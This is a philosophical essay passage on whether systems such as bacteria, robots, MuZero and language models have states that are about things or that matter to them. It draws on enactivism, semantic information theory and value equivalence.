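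### Systems that keep themselves going

A candle flame helps keep itself burning, because its heat melts wax and draws in fresh air, but it can't do anything when the wax runs low. A bacterium can respond when its food runs low. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and tumbles in a new direction when it doesn't. The philosopher Mark Bickhard used this kind of contrast to explain where representation comes from. A bacterium that keeps swimming in effect presupposes that swimming will help keep it alive in the present conditions, and this can be false. If a chemist adds a substance that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors but that it can't digest, the bacterium swims towards the substance and starves. It has failed by the standard of its own survival, which no designer or onlooker has to supply.

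The enactive tradition in cognitive science likewise holds that living things make sense of their surroundings by acting to sustain themselves. Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of its main theorists, argued that the simplest form of this idea can't explain why one living condition is better than another, because a system that merely produces its own parts is either still producing them or dead. He therefore added that when an organism drifts towards the limits of what it can survive, it must act to move away from them.

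Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply this tradition to language models. They set three conditions for being an agent. It must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, this process must determine what is good or bad for it, and it must be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium meets all three. Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane, so some chemicals nourish it and others damage it, and it swims towards the ones it needs. A hospital patient whom a nurse looks after meets only the first two, because the nurse is the source of the interactions.

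Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models aren't agents in this sense. People and machines keep a model running, its loss function comes from outside, and it mostly reacts to prompts. They also point out that a chatbot tends not to notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them. This evidence is weak because, as they mention, developers now train models to check their own reasoning as they go. The claim that a model's activity doesn't affect it holds only while its weights are fixed, since reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to the model's own outputs. Their point that the standard comes from outside is much stronger. A model that fixes a bug in code it wrote applies a standard it got from training, and nothing happens to the model if the bug stays.

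Barandiaran and Almendros don't insist on metabolism, however. A person's habits can also form a network that sustains itself. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher writes philosophy, which helps to keep her a philosopher. They accept that such an identity can generate its own norms. This makes it harder to exclude machines in principle, because a machine might also acquire habits that sustain one another.

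The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who puts more weight on the living body, argues that brains predict things like heartbeat and blood chemistry to regulate them, and that feeling arises from this regulation. But his argument is mainly about consciousness, so it is more relevant to whether anything could matter to a language model than to whether the model's states are about anything.

### The dispute over robots

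Researchers debated these questions about robots long before they asked them about language models. A wheeled robot that backs away when its bumper touches a wall seems to complete one of Uexküll's functional circles, because the touch sets off the movement and the movement ends the touch. In 2001 the theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche asked whether a robot therefore has an Umwelt. He doubted it, because he took an Umwelt to be a world that some subject experiences.

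In the same year, Tom Ziemke and Noel Sharkey were more interested in how a robot acquires its functional circles. They accepted that a learning robot can form connections between cues and actions that no engineer specified. But they also took up Uexküll's observation that a watchmaker makes separate parts and then assembles them, while an animal grows outwards from a single cell. An animal's parts therefore depend on one another, so a severed limb soon decays, whereas a robot's arm will still work a year after it is unplugged.

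The dependence that the order of assembly produces may matter, though it isn't obvious why the order itself should. A robot that has to reach its charger before its battery runs out has something like hunger, since it stops running if it doesn't get there. But someone can carry it to the charger a month later, and it will resume where it left off. A rat that has starved can't recover, because its body was breaking down the whole time. Barandiaran and Almendros make this kind of risk part of their account of norms, and say that ChatGPT operates without it.

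### Measuring what information is worth

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, made the idea of self-maintenance measurable. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To measure it, a researcher scrambles some of the correlations between the system and its environment, lets the system run, and checks whether it becomes less able to keep existing.

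They start with three informal cases. If we move rocks from one field to another, they crumble no faster over the next year, so their correlations with their old field were worth almost nothing to them. If we move a hurricane to another stretch of warm sea under cool air, it will also persist much as before. But a bird that remembers where it hid its food will probably die if we move it to a different forest.

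In an invented example, food lies in one of four places and is either red or green, with every combination equally likely. An agent has stored the place (log₂ 4 = 2 bits) and the colour (log₂ 2 = 1 bit). It has time to visit only one place before it starves, and it goes to the recorded place.

| What scrambling leaves in the record | Bits left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Place and colour | 3 | 100% |
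| Place | 2 | 100% |
| Colour and which half of the field | 2 | 50% |
| Which half of the field | 1 | 50% |
| Colour | 1 | 25% |
| Nothing | 0 | 25% |

Scrambling the agent's record of the colour doesn't affect its survival, but losing any information about the place makes it less likely to survive. If the agent confuses just two of the four places, its chance of survival falls to 75%. The agent therefore has 2 bits of semantic information, and the third bit, which records the colour, is meaningless to it. If red food were poisonous and the agent avoided it, the record of the colour would be semantic information too.

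In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's notation, X is the system's state, Y is the environment's state, and φ is a rule that groups some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is

min over φ of I(X; φ(Y)), as long as viability stays the same.

Viability measures how far the system still exists. The table uses the chance of being alive, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow, though they prefer negative entropy. A system with low entropy stays within a small set of states, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium.

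Their example shows that a system may not need all the information it has about something useful. An agent starts in the middle of five places in a row and knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving. Its survival depends only on knowing whether the food is in those three places, at the far left or at the far right, which takes about 1.37 bits.

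The method gives different results for a language model depending on what we choose to measure. If the system is the stored weights and the timescale is an hour, scrambling the activations so that the model confuses Warsaw with Kraków makes its answers worse but doesn't affect whether the weights survive, so the model resembles the rock. Over two years, though, its developer might replace a model that kept making such mistakes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher chooses the timescale, the boundary of the system and the measure of viability. They suggest making the choice less arbitrary by looking for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information.

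They also mention the artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and releases insulin. Scrambling its readings would endanger the patient but not harm the device. Similarly, when a chatbot recognises a dangerous dose of a painkiller, that information can be vital to the person asking, even if nothing is at stake for the chatbot.

### Useful for survival, or about something?

This definition works well as an account of what helps a system survive. It also applies to a system with no history. Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Donald Davidson, would have semantic information as soon as he saw a cliff and stepped back from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider this independence from the past an advantage over teleosemantics. They also object that teleosemantics applies only to systems that undergo natural selection, but some versions of it include learning and training.

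But a state's effect on survival is a poor guide to what it represents. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, point out that skin darkens in the sun, though we wouldn't normally say that it represents the sun. A tan protects people from sunburn, so if we exchanged the tans of people in sunny and cloudy places, more of them would burn, and over a lifetime some would probably die of it. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, a tan therefore carries semantic information about sunlight. An astronomer's knowledge of the distance to a galaxy is plainly about the galaxy, but by the same definition it carries no semantic information unless her job depends on it.

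The definition also counts some accurate information as mistaken. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that information is mistaken when it harms the system's chances, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But a worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the bear's skin. The bee was right that there was an intruder, yet acting on that information killed it. The same information is valuable if we take the whole colony as the system. With a theory based on selected functions, we can keep treating the bee as the system. Bees have the alarm state because it led earlier bees to defend their colonies, so the state is about intruders whether or not the bee survives.

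The frog presents the opposite problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert identify a state's content with the probabilities of different conditions in the environment, given that state. If 20% of a frog's signals come from flies and the rest from specks, the content is those proportions. It already allows for specks, so a frog that snaps at one hasn't made a mistake on that occasion. This definition is better suited to measuring how much information a system uses than to a theory of representation.

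Ramstead and colleagues propose a different formal account, which also assigns content to the internal states of systems far from equilibrium. It builds on the free-energy principle, according to which organisms perceive and act in ways that reduce their uncertainty about the world. They call their position a fictionalism centred on the organism, meaning that contents are scientifically useful ways of describing its states. They think the theory also explains how these states come to be about things. The strongest reading of "for the system" requires more than this, because such descriptions could be useful mainly to the scientist.

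### MuZero and the parts of a game that matter

A system can also have states that a goal has shaped although it isn't alive. MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns to plan without knowing the rules that govern how a game unfolds. One part of it turns the board or screen into a hidden state, s. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, a, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state:

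(r, s′) = g(s, a).

A third part uses each hidden state to predict which move to play (the policy) and how well the game will go from there (the value). MuZero simulates many sequences of moves in this way and picks a promising one.

Training compares MuZero's predicted rewards, policies and values with what happened in actual games and with the results of its own search, but never checks whether a hidden state matches the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and that it can take whatever form helps with the predictions. At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero nevertheless matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

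The idea behind this training is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) defined in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning programs estimate how good a situation is by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the situation that follows:

new estimate = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where E is an average over what might happen, v(s′) is the value of the next situation, and γ is slightly less than 1 so that later rewards count for less. Two models of the world are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same new estimates.

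Suppose opening a door leads to a red room half the time and a blue room the other half. Both rooms have a value of 10, the door gives no reward and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The correct estimate for opening the door is 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9. A model that always predicts the red room also gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is equally good for planning even though it is wrong about the world. Now suppose the agent has a second goal, for which the blue room has a value of 20 and the red room still has a value of 10. The correct estimate for that goal is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, but the model still gives 9. Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models give correct estimates as we add policies and value functions, until only a correct model of the environment is left. An agent with one narrow goal can therefore ignore much of the world that it would have to track if it had many different goals.

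*Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up from 2021, contrasts this with older methods that model the environment without considering what the model is for. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) says that programs like MuZero can control a game successfully even though they discard details of what they observe. It also warns that a single probe can't evaluate both the states that help a system predict and the states that help it decide.

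An experiment with MuZero shows why the warning matters. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network that tries to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. The decoder drew the stones in Go accurately but often left out the ball in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Yet the Breakout version scored about 359 points on average, which would be very hard without tracking the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error, even though losing track of it would ruin the game. The accurate pictures of Go are also weaker evidence than they seem, because training with a decoder may have led the hidden states to preserve the board.

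MuZero's states also reflect its own way of playing. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on Breakout and two simple control tasks. The more a way of acting differed from those MuZero had followed during training, the less accurate its predictions were, so it had only partly achieved value equivalence. But its search favours moves to which its policy already gives high probability, so the search stays mostly where the predictions are good.

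On a teleosemantic view, MuZero's states can be right or wrong because training kept them for helping to predict how games would go. A state that leads MuZero to predict a win from a lost position is wrong. This doesn't require a metabolism or a body, so MuZero is a strong counterexample to the claim that only living things can have states whose content depends on a goal.

### Is a reward something to lose?

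A defender of the self-maintenance view can reply that winning is the engineers' goal. If the engineers recorded each win as a loss and each loss as a win, the same algorithm would train MuZero to lose, and the losing network would last as long as the original. This change would alter what counts as success without putting the program in danger, whereas the mutant bacterium that swims away from food starves.

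The goal came from outside, but that alone doesn't show that nothing can be good or bad for the network. Evolution made burns painful to us without our choosing it, and burns are still bad for us. A better objection is that a low reward only makes some moves less likely in future, which doesn't obviously harm the network.

Models do depend on success in another way, since developers keep and copy the ones that perform well. In their post on the vector grounding problem, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state has the right kind of history if carrying information helped the system to persist or reproduce. This is a reasonable condition for content, but persistence through copying isn't enough to make anything good for the thing copied. People copy a popular recipe for centuries and forget a dull one, but no one thinks being forgotten is bad for the recipe. Selection can even favor traits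 that harm the individual, as it does in the honeybee.

In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a device that keeps a temperature or speed steady. In both, engineers tune states to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success. A teleosemantic theorist can accept that the controller's states have simple contents, such as how far the temperature is from its target. The honeybee example shows that a state can be correct without doing its owner any good, so the controller's states can have content even if nothing is at stake for the controller. Selected functions and rewards can give a system's states conditions of success, but neither is enough to show that the success is good for the system.

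### Which system would have the stake?

If something could be good or bad for a language model, we would also have to say what "the model" is. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to identify the system in GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The numbers that represent the input change at every step, the network applies the same fixed operations to every input, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

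Training selects the weights and developers copy them, so they are the natural choice for a theory based on history. But one set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once without changing in any of them. If half of these conversations go badly, it is hard to see how that would be bad for the weights. They are also a file, which can sit unused for years without deteriorating.

A single conversation is a better candidate for having present states, because the activations occur during it. It can contain a failure, a correction and a second attempt. But it doesn't sustain itself as an animal does, and a good answer often ends the conversation because the user has what they wanted.

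The character a model voices seems to have the most at stake, since it can express preferences and fears, though nothing dies when a model writes a story in which a monk dies of plague. The Assistant is a harder case because it deals with real people, and the model's emotion concepts influence how it treats them. But it can be calm in one conversation and desperate in another at the same time, and its developer can give the same character new weights. Anyone who thinks things can go well or badly for the Assistant would therefore have to say whether there is one Assistant or thousands.

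An agent that combines a model with tools and stored notes has more continuity than the model alone. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. Such an agent could even have to pay for its own computing. Suppose one starts with $10, spends $1 a day on computing, and earns money by running a small online shop. Each morning it stocks one of two products, only one of which will sell that day, for a profit of $2 before the cost of computing. If it can tell which one from the day's orders, it gains $1 every day. If we scramble what it learns from the orders, it chooses correctly only half the time, so each day it is equally likely to gain or lose $1, and it is certain to run out of money eventually.

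The agent has one bit of semantic information each day by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. They would call this information observed rather than stored because the agent acquires it while operating. Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that the shop doesn't produce its own parts and that its owner decided it should stay in business. But the shop's continued operation would depend on whether its states are accurate, which isn't true of a stored set of weights.

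Even then, the language model itself might have nothing to lose. If the owner replaced it overnight with another company's model and kept the accounts and notes, the shop would open as usual in the morning. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system may get their contents from different histories and roles. The model's states could be about prices because of its training, while accuracy about prices would matter to the shop's survival.
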